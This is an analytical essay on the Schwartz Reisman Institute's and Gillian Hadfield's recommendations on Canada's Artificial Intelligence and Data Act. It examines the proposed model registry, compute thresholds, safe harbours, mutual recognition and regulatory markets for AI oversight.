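# The Schwartz Reisman Institute's recommendations on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

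## The proposed act and the institute's first comments, 2022 to mid-2023

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. The federal government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, alongside two privacy acts, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have placed duties on businesses that build or run "high-impact" AI systems and given a federal minister the power to enforce them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, at the University of Toronto, began commenting on the bill in 2022. Its director at the time, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management, sent a parliamentary committee six recommendations in November 2023.

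The institute is named after its founding donors, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, and calls itself a "research and solutions hub" in *Who We Are*. David Lie, a computer security researcher, has since become its director.

### Bill C-27 and its path through Parliament

AIDA, in Part 3 of Bill C-27, was new, but the bill's other two parts revived earlier proposals. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) explains that the government had tried to reform private-sector privacy law in November 2020 with Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. Part 1 of Bill C-27 contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, on how businesses handle personal information, and Part 2 set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions.

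A Canadian bill goes through three readings in each house of Parliament. Members do not debate it at first reading. At second reading, they debate its principle and scope and vote on whether to send it to a committee, according to *Executive Summary* (2025) on HillNotes, the Library of Parliament's research blog. The committee then studies the bill clause by clause and can amend it before it returns to the full chamber for the report stage and third reading. Once both houses have passed the same text, Royal Assent turns the bill into an act, though its provisions may take effect later.

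The House of Commons debated Bill C-27 at second reading from November 2022 to 24 April 2023. It approved the bill on the last day in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. The bill then went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which held its first meeting on it that September. Hadfield's recommendations came during committee study, when an outside expert has the best chance of changing a bill's wording.

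### What the act required

AIDA's regulatory part covered only the private sector. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. Its duties fell mostly on the "person responsible" for an AI system. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a law firm's comparison of the original clauses with later changes, reproduces the definition, which covers anyone who, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, designs or develops a system, makes it available for use, or manages its operation. "Person" included partnerships, trusts and other legal entities, so several companies could be responsible for one system.

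Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted AIDA, gave an example in a companion document. AGORA, a database of AI policy, has an unofficial copy titled *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. In the example, a university researcher publishes a new model but has no duties under AIDA, because the activity is not commercial and a model alone is not a complete AI system. Firm A then trains the model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, so it must meet the duties for developing a system and making it available. Firm B buys and runs the system, and is responsible only for how it manages the operation.

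The duties themselves were short, and each depended on rules that did not yet exist.

| Section | Duty | What regulations still had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | For anyone using anonymized data in a regulated activity: measures on how to anonymize and manage it | The content of those measures |
| 7 | Assess whether a system is high-impact | The criteria for "high-impact", and how to assess |
| 8 | Measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | The content of those measures, and when unequal treatment counts as justified |
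| 9 | Monitor compliance with the mitigation measures and whether they work | The content of the monitoring |
| 10 | Keep records of the measures and of the reasons behind the section 7 assessment | Which records, and in what form |
| 11 | Publish a plain-language description of a high-impact system | Timing, manner and any further content |
| 12 | Report to the minister any material harm that a high-impact system has caused or will probably cause | The meaning of "material harm", and the form of notice |

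The act did define "harm" as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or economic loss to them. A collapse of confidence in a market would have counted only through the losses it caused individuals, a limit that Hadfield later criticized. The act also defined "biased output" as output that, without justification, treats someone adversely on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

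To enforce the duties, the minister could order a person to provide records. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a person had broken sections 6 to 12 or disobeyed an order for records, the minister could require the person to conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor to do so, at the person's own expense. The minister could then order the person to fix what the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order those responsible to stop using it or offering it. The minister could file any of these orders with the Federal Court, which would make it enforceable as an order of that court.

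The act set out three kinds of penalty. The first was administrative fines meant to encourage compliance, but the act only gave a power to create a scheme for them by regulation. The second was prosecution for breaching sections 6 to 12, or for obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor. On indictment, the more serious form of prosecution, a company faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. It could avoid conviction by showing due diligence. The third kind was for three new crimes, separate from the regulatory duties: using unlawfully obtained personal information to build or run an AI system; releasing a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred; and releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss followed.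 For these crimes, the maximum fine for a company rose to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

The maximum fines were precise, but the conduct they applied to was still largely undefined. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, presented this openness as deliberate. Opening the second-reading debate on 4 November 2022, he told the House that the law could "grow and evolve over time" (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*). ISED did not intend to apply the duties before the first regulations were ready, which removes the worst of the unfairness, but members of Parliament still had to vote on the law without knowing how much it would cover.

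ISED gave some indication of that reach in its companion document, which Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* dates to 13 March 2023. ISED named four kinds of system that interested the government: those that screen people for jobs or services such as credit, those that identify people or infer things about them from biometric data, those that can influence behaviour at scale, such as online recommendation systems, and those critical to health and safety. It also set out a two-year timetable from Royal Assent: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more before the rules took effect. ISED expected AIDA to come into force no sooner than 2025.

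### The AI and Data Commissioner

ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* listed "establishing an AI and Data Commissioner" among the things AIDA would do, with a role that included monitoring companies and ordering audits. The companion document likewise describes a new statutory role at the head of a centre of expertise. The bill's own wording was weaker. Under section 33, the minister *may* designate a senior official of the minister's own department as commissioner, to help administer and enforce the regulatory part of the act, but no clause required the minister to appoint anyone.

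The office also had no powers of its own. The minister could delegate to the commissioner any ministerial power, duty or function under that part of the act, including the power to order audits or stop the use of a system, but not the power to make regulations. The Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, would make the most important regulations, including those setting the criteria for a high-impact system. The commissioner could have been a strong regulator or a minor adviser, depending on what the minister delegated. The law firm Blakes contrasted the position with that of the Privacy Commissioner, an independent agent of Parliament.

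ISED argued for this design in the companion document, which AGORA reproduces. AI governance was new and changing fast, it said, so decisions about enforcement would also be decisions about policy, and the two should stay close together under the minister's direction in the early years. The minister could refer a case for prosecution, but the Public Prosecution Service would decide whether to proceed.

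Critics wanted Parliament to define "high-impact system" in the act itself and an independent regulator to enforce the act. CIPPIC's *Planned Obsolescence* includes both demands, citing a November 2022 report by Christelle Tessono and colleagues. On both points, Hadfield later supported the government's original approach, which left the details to regulations and enforcement to a commissioner whom the minister appoints.

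### Arai's article and its use in the House

The institute first responded to AIDA with an explainer, *Five things to know about Bill C-27* (2022), by Maggie Arai, a policy researcher at the institute with a law degree. Arai welcomed the bill as "an exciting step forward". She noted that the act followed the European Union's draft AI Act in grading systems by risk but was far less prescriptive. She also noted that the act did not define which systems were high-impact, specify in detail what the duties would require, or settle which minister would be in charge. Cabinet could designate a minister, and otherwise the job would fall to the Minister of Industry.

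Arai's summary overstated the act's requirements on one point. It listed "ensuring the anonymization of data" among the main requirements, but section 6 only required those who already used anonymized data to set rules for how they used it.

In the one sentence that anticipated Hadfield's later proposals, Arai wrote that the mention of an independent auditor left open the possibility of "regulatory markets". In such a market, which Hadfield would put to the committee in 2023, the government licenses private regulators that compete for clients, and regulated firms must buy oversight from one of them. Section 15 similarly had a private firm do the checking and the government set its qualifications. But the audit came only after the minister suspected a breach, and the auditor would examine possible breaches of the act without designing any rules. Arai did not recommend a regulatory market,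 and AIDA would have needed a licensing system and a standing duty to buy oversight to support one.

The institute published almost nothing else on AIDA that year. The other four pieces in its series on Bill C-27, as listed among its commentaries, are about the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. They discuss that act's reliance on de-identified data, its treatment of young people, its effect on online platforms, and its neglect of collective harms.

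On 7 March 2023 the Liberal MP Chandra Arya read out six passages from Arai's article while speaking in favour of the bill at second reading. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Arya used them to explain what AIDA would do and to show that outside experts welcomed it. Arya included Arai's remark that parts of the bill could be improved, but left out the section on what was still undefined and the warning that "the devil is in the details". The MP also stopped reading the passage on audits just before the sentence on regulatory markets. Arya repeated Arai's overstatement about anonymization, which put it in the parliamentary record.

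### The op-ed of spring 2023

After the vote of 24 April, Hadfield, Arai and Gazendam joined the argument over AIDA's lack of detail with an article in *The Hill Times*, a newspaper that covers Parliament. *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward* defended leaving the specifics to regulations. It argued that a general act would keep up better with the technology, because legislation is slow to change while expert agencies can revise regulations through a quicker and less political process. But it objected to the two-year wait for those regulations. The delay, it argued, would undo most of the benefit because businesses would not know what was allowed, and it suggested that later updates would be just as slow.

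As a remedy, they proposed a "safe harbour", a set of temporary conditions that would protect anyone who met them from liability. Without clear rules on algorithmic bias, a company with a model that decides who gets a loan can either shelve the model or release it and risk the consequences. With a safe harbour, it could release the model once certified organizations had assessed its impact and tested its performance. The first regulations could set out how auditors are certified, which would also help an auditing industry grow. They added that the government could already use existing law to address many concerns, and pointed to an institute white paper on consumer protection and AI in financial services.

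Five days before the vote, the law professor Michael Geist (2023) had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Geist wrote that the government should start over because the bill left "virtually all of the heavy lifting" to regulations that would take years, and because it had never had a full public consultation. Hadfield and colleagues replied to this kind of objection, though not to Geist by name, that delaying legislation could never reduce uncertainty as AIDA with safe harbours would. Their reply is persuasive only if the safe harbours come quickly. An auditor who certifies a lending model as fair needs a standard of fairness to apply, and ISED had set aside two years to write such standards. In their op-ed, Hadfield and colleagues explain how to certify auditors but not who would settle the standard sooner. They also don't answer Geist's democratic objection, since Parliament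 has no further vote in the "less political" process they praise.

### Whose views these are

Arai's article uses "we" throughout and appeared on the institute's site, so it is fair to call it institute commentary, but it is a staff researcher's explainer and not a set of recommendations that the institute adopted. The op-ed gives the views of the three people who wrote it, the director and two policy researchers (the second was Isaac Gazendam). Arya came close to presenting these documents as a single institute position by telling the House that the institute had "studied this bill" before quoting Arai.

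The November 2023 brief, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (Hadfield, 2023), is even more personal. Hadfield wrote it in the first person, "as a scholar" and as a member of the government's AI advisory council, and signed it with five titles, listing the directorship fourth. Hadfield also testified to the committee in a personal capacity in January 2024. The six recommendations are therefore best attributed to Hadfield, though the staff contributed to the thinking behind them. Several sentences of the brief's case for safe harbours, including most of the loan example, come almost word for word from the op-ed that Arai and Gazendam co-wrote.

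## The November 2023 brief on which systems and harms the law should cover

Much of Hadfield's brief responded to a change in the government's position. On 3 October 2023, a week after appearing before INDU, François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), wrote to the committee listing amendments the government would support. Hadfield opposed three of them: defining high-impact systems by a list of uses, aligning AIDA with the EU's AI Act, and writing more of the detail into the act. The brief's first recommendation added a concern with systemic harm and a registry of large models, neither of which was in the letter.

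The minister's list had seven classes of use:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide a service to a person, at what cost and in what order
- biometric data used to identify people or to infer their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms, including search engines
- health care and emergency services
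- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- help for police officers in enforcing the law

A system would count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall into one of the listed classes. Cabinet could amend the list later. Section 7, which would have required firms to assess their own systems, would be removed. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Their developers would have to assess impact, test their safeguards and describe the system's limits in plain language. These proposals were still an outline when Hadfield responded on 6 November. The minister sent the committee the full wording on 28 November.

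### Systemic harm

AIDA covered only harm to individuals. Hadfield objected that some damage falls on a whole market or institution. Trading algorithms that react to one another could destabilize Canada's financial markets, a danger the Ontario Securities Commission had just raised in a report. Elaborate fraud could drive investors away, and text generators that repeat falsehoods could undermine confidence in elections. Hadfield also cited cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure. The minister's list would not have covered most of these systems, since it includes neither trading nor infrastructure.

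Hadfield proposed widening the definition of "high-impact system" to include AI likely to cause systemic harm in any domain. That would probably not have been enough, because section 8 required firms to mitigate risks of "harm", and Hadfield did not ask the committee to change the definition of that word. A trading firm would have come under the act, but it would only have had to reduce the risk of losses to individuals, with no duty to consider the stability of the market. The brief also does not address what a federal AI act would add to the work of securities regulators, who already police trading.

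In their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), two university policy centres, the Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, asked the committee to extend the definition of harm itself to groups and communities. They had a different concern, that racial profiling may be hard to prove in any single case and evident only across a population. Wording meant for that problem would not obviously cover a market crash, so a committee persuaded by both submissions would have needed two amendments.

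### How the registry would work

The second half of the recommendation is the most developed proposal in the brief. Hadfield was willing to see it in AIDA or in a separate law, and laid it out in steps:

1. The government sets a threshold based on a model's capabilities and its size, which it could measure by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) or by compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). The threshold should sit "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.
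2. Every developer of a model above the threshold must join. The developer describes the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, but keeps the model and the data files.
3. A developer who discloses too little, or deceives the registry, faces substantial penalties, including at least de-registration.
4. Nobody may deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers can ask a developer for proof of registration.

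The case for a registry is that governments know only what AI companies choose to tell them. With a registry, officials could better enforce existing laws, such as export controls and the ban on biological weapons, and would gain expertise for later rules. Registering would require little of companies, so one that avoided it would draw attention to itself. Hadfield also argued on democratic grounds that executives who answer to shareholders should not alone decide how fast to release such models or how to test them. A confidential registry of descriptions would leave those decisions with the executives, but it would help a government that later wanted to take them away.

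Most of this text is older than the brief. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) had made the same proposal in July in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank whose president was then Cuéllar. They contrasted their confidential registry with the public database in the EU's draft act, and named three American departments that could run it. In the brief, Hadfield reused whole paragraphs from the article, including the threshold, but named no Canadian department. Hadfield also kept a sentence about how existing federal laws on export controls might allow a start without new legislation, which in the article directly followed the list of American departments, but did not say which Canadian statute would serve.

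The article's author note also discloses that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, a role not included in the five titles under the brief. The omission hardly suggests a favour to OpenAI, since the registry would have burdened the company's next model, but the committee had reason to want to know about the role.

Hadfield presented registration as much less burdensome than licensing, with no other substantive requirements "for the time being". The third and fourth steps together make it stricter than this description suggests. If only registered models are lawful, a government that removes a model from the register has banned it. The ban would be for poor disclosure rather than poor safety, but the effect would be the same for a business that had built its product on the model.

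### The threshold in numbers

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would place Hadfield's threshold between the US and EU thresholds. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the GPT-4 estimate. The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators agreed that December, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about half the GPT-4 estimate. A model trained with twice GPT-4's compute would have had to register under Hadfield's scheme and would have exceeded the EU threshold, but its developer would not have had to notify the US government under the order's threshold.

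Hadfield later moved towards the American figure. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a much fuller design that Hadfield co-wrote, suggested 10²⁶ as an example threshold when no existing model had reached it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, had identified more than thirty models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵. Any count for late 2026, at either threshold, has to rest on similar estimates. Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, which is a fair point in the registry's favour.

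A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep revising the thresholds and would not rely on compute alone. In their example, a model also qualifies if its developer trained it on at least 10¹⁴ tokens (short pieces of text), or if it uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time. A model that specializes in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that demonstrably makes such work easier, qualifies at 10²³ operations. They would have preferred to measure dangerous capabilities directly but judged the available tests inadequate. This poses a difficulty for the brief, which used GPT-4's capabilities as its standard but did not say how an official would compare another model with them.

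### A downloadable model that nobody registers

The ban on unregistered models works well when a company sells access to a model on its own servers, because customers want proof of registration and a company that can't provide it loses their business. But if a foreign developer posts a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download, without ever contacting the Canadian government, copies run on other people's machines and no single company can withdraw them.

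In that case the ban would fall on the Canadian start-up or hospital that uses the model. It could not avoid the ban by registering the model, because the brief gives that duty to developers and a user seldom knows how the developer trained the model. It would have to stop using a model that might be safe, and the government would learn nothing about the developer.

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to report how much of a model they release openly, publish a searchable list of registered models, and give users six to twelve months to prepare. They would focus enforcement on business customers, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. A firm could check the list before building on a model, but it would still have no lawful way to use one whose developer refuses to register. A workable scheme would probably have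 to let a distributor or a large user file whatever is known about the model.

### What became of the idea elsewhere

Hadfield cited the American order as a step towards registration. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed another that directs agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. Federal vetting of new models is now voluntary, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, but the government can still act abruptly. In June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards. Hadfield had hoped that export control law might support a register, but the government used it here for an emergency order, which Third Way criticizes as ad hoc.

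New York has come closest to the registry in form. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate in the state any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model, though the state office in charge can require more. That office will publish a list of the developers who have filed.

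| Scheme | Who or what it covers | What the government learns | Are users barred from unregistered models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's brief, 2023 | Models slightly above GPT-4 | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Yes |
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | That the model exists; for those with dual-use capabilities, also security measures and test results | No |
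| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or any of three other triggers | The brief's items plus hardware, security, evaluations and monitoring | Yes, with the focus on businesses |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Identity, ownership, contacts | No |

A developer that fails to file in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish or transmit a required document. The RAISE Act partly makes up for limited filing elsewhere. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use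 of models, by default every three months.

The RAISE Act would not cover Hadfield's main example of systemic harm, a stock market crash set off by trading systems. The act defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion, and a separate clause excludes any loss in the value of equity. The EU's rules are closer in content to the brief. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ threshold and keep technical documentation, on matters such as training data and compute, that the regulator can request.

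It is too early to tell whether governments learn much from registration. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and had opened registration by mid-November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). There is also a case for registering companies rather than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. New York's revenue test partly follows this approach.

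### Degree of impact instead of a list of uses

In the third recommendation, Hadfield rejected the minister's seven classes as both too narrow and too broad. A list tends to cover the uses that have been in the news. The EU's draft, for example, included credit scoring, which had drawn much attention, but left out housing, which had not. A list also covers harmless tools along with dangerous ones. Hadfield wanted the act to apply according to a system's actual impact, whatever its field.

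The minister's list did not include education. A grammar checker changes little about how a school works, but a chatbot that replaces teachers or tutors could set back a child's development, especially if only some groups of pupils get one. Health care was on the list, but software that books appointments is "not obviously high impact", in Hadfield's words, while software that decides on treatment with little oversight from a doctor could well be high impact.

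The health example is valid, because the minister's class covered any use "in relation to" health care. Other classes were narrower than Hadfield's word "domain" suggests. The employment class dealt with decisions about workers, so it would not have covered a spelling tool in a personnel office. A list can also include exceptions, and the minister had already exempted biometric checks used to confirm a person's identity with their consent. Hadfield thought over-inclusion was harder to fix than gaps, but the minister could have exempted booking software by adding one line.

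The harder problem is how a firm would know in advance which duties apply to it, since impact depends on what customers do. A company might sell its chatbot as a homework aid, and a school board short of staff might then use it in place of tutors. The code would be the same, and the developer may never hear of the change. Similarly, a clinic might start letting its appointment software decide which patients wait longest. If "actual" impact means impact after release, the firm learns its duties too late to carry out those that come before release. If it means expected impact, someone has to predict it, and the brief does not say who or by what test. Under the original bill, firms would have made that prediction themselves, using criteria set by regulation.

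The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy preferred the minister's approach and called the move away from self-assessment a step in the right direction. Like Hadfield, they feared gaps, mentioning financial services and immigration. They proposed combining factors in the act for judging impact, a minimum list of systems that would always be covered, and a power to add others by regulation. This seems the better design, because a firm with a system on the list would know the law applied to it, and the factors would give regulators a principled way to cover the chatbot tutor. The design would still need some way to exempt the booking software.

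### Mutual recognition instead of copying EU law

The minister wanted AIDA to match the EU's AI Act and the rules of other advanced economies, so that Canadian firms could sell abroad more easily. Hadfield agreed with the aim but thought the method gave away Canadian sovereignty. No Canadian policymaker had contributed substantively to the EU's law, which Hadfield described as more aggressive than Canada's approach and aimed mainly at preventing harm. If Parliament wrote European provisions into a statute, it would have to amend the statute to keep up with changes to them.

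The letter had proposed more modest changes. Its new definition of AI came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, of which Canada is a member, and the other changes divided duties among those who build, sell and run a system, much as ISED had already outlined in its companion document. The minister was moving away from Europe on one point, the coverage of search engines and content moderation. Michael Geist told IT World Canada that this would make Canada "an outlier" compared with both the EU and the US.

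Hadfield suggested mutual recognition instead of alignment, and compared it to a driver's licence. A person licensed in Ontario can drive in another province, an American state, Germany or Brazil without a new test, because those places accept Ontario's testing as good enough. In the same way, Canada and a partner could each accept AI systems that comply with the other's rules. A short clause in AIDA would let the minister designate the partners by regulation.

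The comparison makes the idea look slightly better than it is. Foreign driving licences mostly serve visitors, and people who settle in a new country usually have to get a local one. An AI product on permanent sale is more like a settler than a visitor. Countries also agree on what competent driving looks like, whereas Canada and the EU, by Hadfield's account, did not agree on how cautious to be about AI.

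The clause could have opened Canada to European systems, but Canadian systems would have gained access to Europe only if the EU accepted that compliance with AIDA protected its citizens about as well as its own act did. The EU's act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, while AIDA as first drafted provided for an audit only once the minister suspected a breach, so European officials would have had little basis for recognizing AIDA compliance. The minister's amendments, which required impact assessments and testing before release, would have given them a stronger one. Some of the alignment that Hadfield opposed would therefore have made mutual recognition easier to get.

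New York's RAISE Act shows what a government can do on its own. The state office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule counts as complying with New York's. The state needs nobody else's agreement because it is relaxing only its own requirement. For the same reason, the arrangement gives New York's companies no rights anywhere else.

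### Detail in regulations, with an exception

The sixth recommendation was to keep AIDA's original structure, contrary to the minister's plan to put more into the act. Under that plan, the act itself would have required the developer of a high-impact system to assess its effects, reduce its risks, build in human oversight, test it and write a manual for whoever runs it. Hadfield repeated the op-ed's argument that regulations are quicker to change than an act, and could now add that AIDA had been before Parliament for almost a year and a half.

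This is a good argument for keeping test methods and numerical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker one against the duties the minister listed. A requirement to test a system before release will not go out of date soon, and the letter left the details of most duties to regulations anyway. Hadfield's confidence in the speed of regulations is also hard to reconcile with the brief's second recommendation, which states that "regulatory mechanisms do not move quickly" and criticizes the two-year wait for the first set.

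The brief answered Geist's democratic objection no better than the op-ed had, because a cabinet that can bring a class of systems under the law in a few months can also remove one that quickly. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also objected that the bill left its scope to be set by regulation and that the government had consulted too little before introducing it.

Hadfield agreed with the critics about systemic harm. The brief concedes that future regulations might address such harm, but says that the "magnitude and severity" of the risks warrant covering it in the act itself. The same reasoning would support writing other important limits into the act, including the definition of a high-impact system that the minister wanted to add.

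The two positions can be partly reconciled if Parliament decides which harms count and what is forbidden, and the government sets details such as thresholds. Regulations cannot go beyond the act that authorizes them, so an act that defines harm as harm to individuals gives cabinet weak grounds for rules about the stability of markets. Only Parliament could have removed that limit. The registry also needed a statute, at least for its ban on using unregistered models, but its threshold could have been set in regulations and updated as the technology changed. Hadfield did not state such a rule, and it would have allowed much of what the minister proposed.

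## The November 2023 brief on who should enforce the law, and how

ISED expected to take two years after Royal Assent to write AIDA's first regulations, a delay that mattered more because Hadfield wanted to keep the detail in regulations. The brief's second recommendation proposes two remedies, regulatory markets and safe harbours from liability, both of which the institute had mentioned in earlier articles. The fifth recommendation concerns the AI and Data Commissioner, the public official at the top of the system, whom Hadfield wanted the minister to continue appointing.

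### Safe harbours

In the spring 2023 op-ed, certified organizations would test a lender's model, but no one was given the job of deciding what counted as fair. In the brief, Hadfield gives that job to the government, which would create safe harbours by setting a metric or naming a safety procedure for a particular use of AI, for a limited time. The lender would test its model against the metric before releasing it. A company that found the conditions too cautious could ignore them and manage its legal risk as usual. The first safe harbours would cover only uses where officials were confident of preventing most of the harm.

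Hadfield's example of a condition is equal accuracy across a defined set of demographic groups, but a model can meet it and still treat one group much worse. In a hypothetical case, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and half the applicants in each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and the model approves | 480 | 420 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses | 20 | 80 |
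| Would default, and the model refuses | 420 | 480 |
| Would default, but the model approves | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 4% | 16% |

The model is right 900 times out of 1,000 for each group, so it passes. But most of its mistakes in group A are loans to people who will default, while most in group B are refusals of people who would have repaid. The safe harbour protects the lender even though a creditworthy applicant in group B is four times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

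The government could pick a better metric, such as the share of creditworthy applicants refused. It would then have to choose which errors to equalize, because an imperfect model usually can't equalize every kind at once when groups repay at different rates. Such choices are a large part of what ISED had set aside two years to consult on. Even Hadfield and Clark, in the version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that a law journal published in 2026, call technical standard-setting "simply inappropriate" for discrimination, which courts and specialized regulators judge case by case. They were objecting to standards written by private bodies. A government metric would have more democratic authority, but it would still reduce discrimination to a number.

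It is also unclear what the lender would gain during the two-year wait. ISED did not plan to apply AIDA's regulatory duties until the regulations were ready, so the lender would have faced no liability under them. Its legal risk in the meantime would have come from other law, such as the Canadian Human Rights Act or provincial negligence law, and a regulation under AIDA could not have removed that risk. A safe harbour would mostly have given lenders early notice of what would be acceptable under AIDA. That would help a company decide whether to spend a year on a model, but it is much less than the exemption from liability that Hadfield describes.

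### How a regulatory market would work

Safe harbours still depend on officials to write the tests, work that private firms would mostly do in a regulatory market. Hadfield had proposed such markets in a 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. Clark and Hadfield (2020) applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released in December 2019. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. Clark and Hadfield started from the imbalance of money and talent between industry and government. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion. They argued that if the law created paying customers for oversight, investors would fund it and safety researchers would leave AI companies to sell it.

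The brief takes much of its description of the scheme from that paper, in places almost word for word. The scheme involves the government, private regulators (which may be businesses or non-profits) and the "targets", the companies they regulate. In Clark and Hadfield's example of self-driving cars, the government sets a maximum accident rate. Several organizations apply for a licence by showing that their methods would keep accidents below that rate, and every carmaker must then sign a contract with one of the licence holders. A private regulator might demand data from the cars, use machine learning to find risky behaviour and order the carmaker to fix it. It could also impose fines, with authority that comes partly from the contract and partly from the government.

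A carmaker that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients. If there are too many, it can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it. The scheme differs from self-regulation because the carmaker can't opt out, and from an audit because the private regulator writes the detailed rules as well as checking that they are followed.

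Hadfield and Clark also propose a way to deal with differing national rules. They imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Regulators 1 to 3 inspect the training data, regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the results, and regulator 7 convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the checks on training data. A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. Governments would not need to negotiate with one another, unlike under the mutual recognition that Hadfield recommended elsewhere in the brief. But companies would benefit only where countries happened to license the same regulators.

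### The danger of lenient regulators

Companies that can choose their regulator have an incentive to pick a lenient one, and this encourages regulators that depend on their fees to be lenient. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy raised a similar objection to the audits already in AIDA, citing research that found regulatory audits to be poor when the audited company selects and pays the auditor.

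Clark and Hadfield took the danger seriously. Their main cautionary example is the credit rating agencies, private firms whose bond grades became part of American financial regulation. Bond issuers have paid for the grades since the 1970s. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage-backed securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Competition did not help much. After errors forced Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it recovered by rating more optimistically than its rivals. Hadfield left all this out of the brief, so the committee read about the benefits of competing regulators but not about their best-known failure.

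Clark and Hadfield reply that private regulators should compete on price and efficiency but never on quality, because a regulator that misses the government's targets loses its licence. Nobody held the rating agencies to such targets. American regulators shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 act prohibited the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating their methods. Clark and Hadfield add that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that competitors would have an incentive to expose a regulator that cheated.

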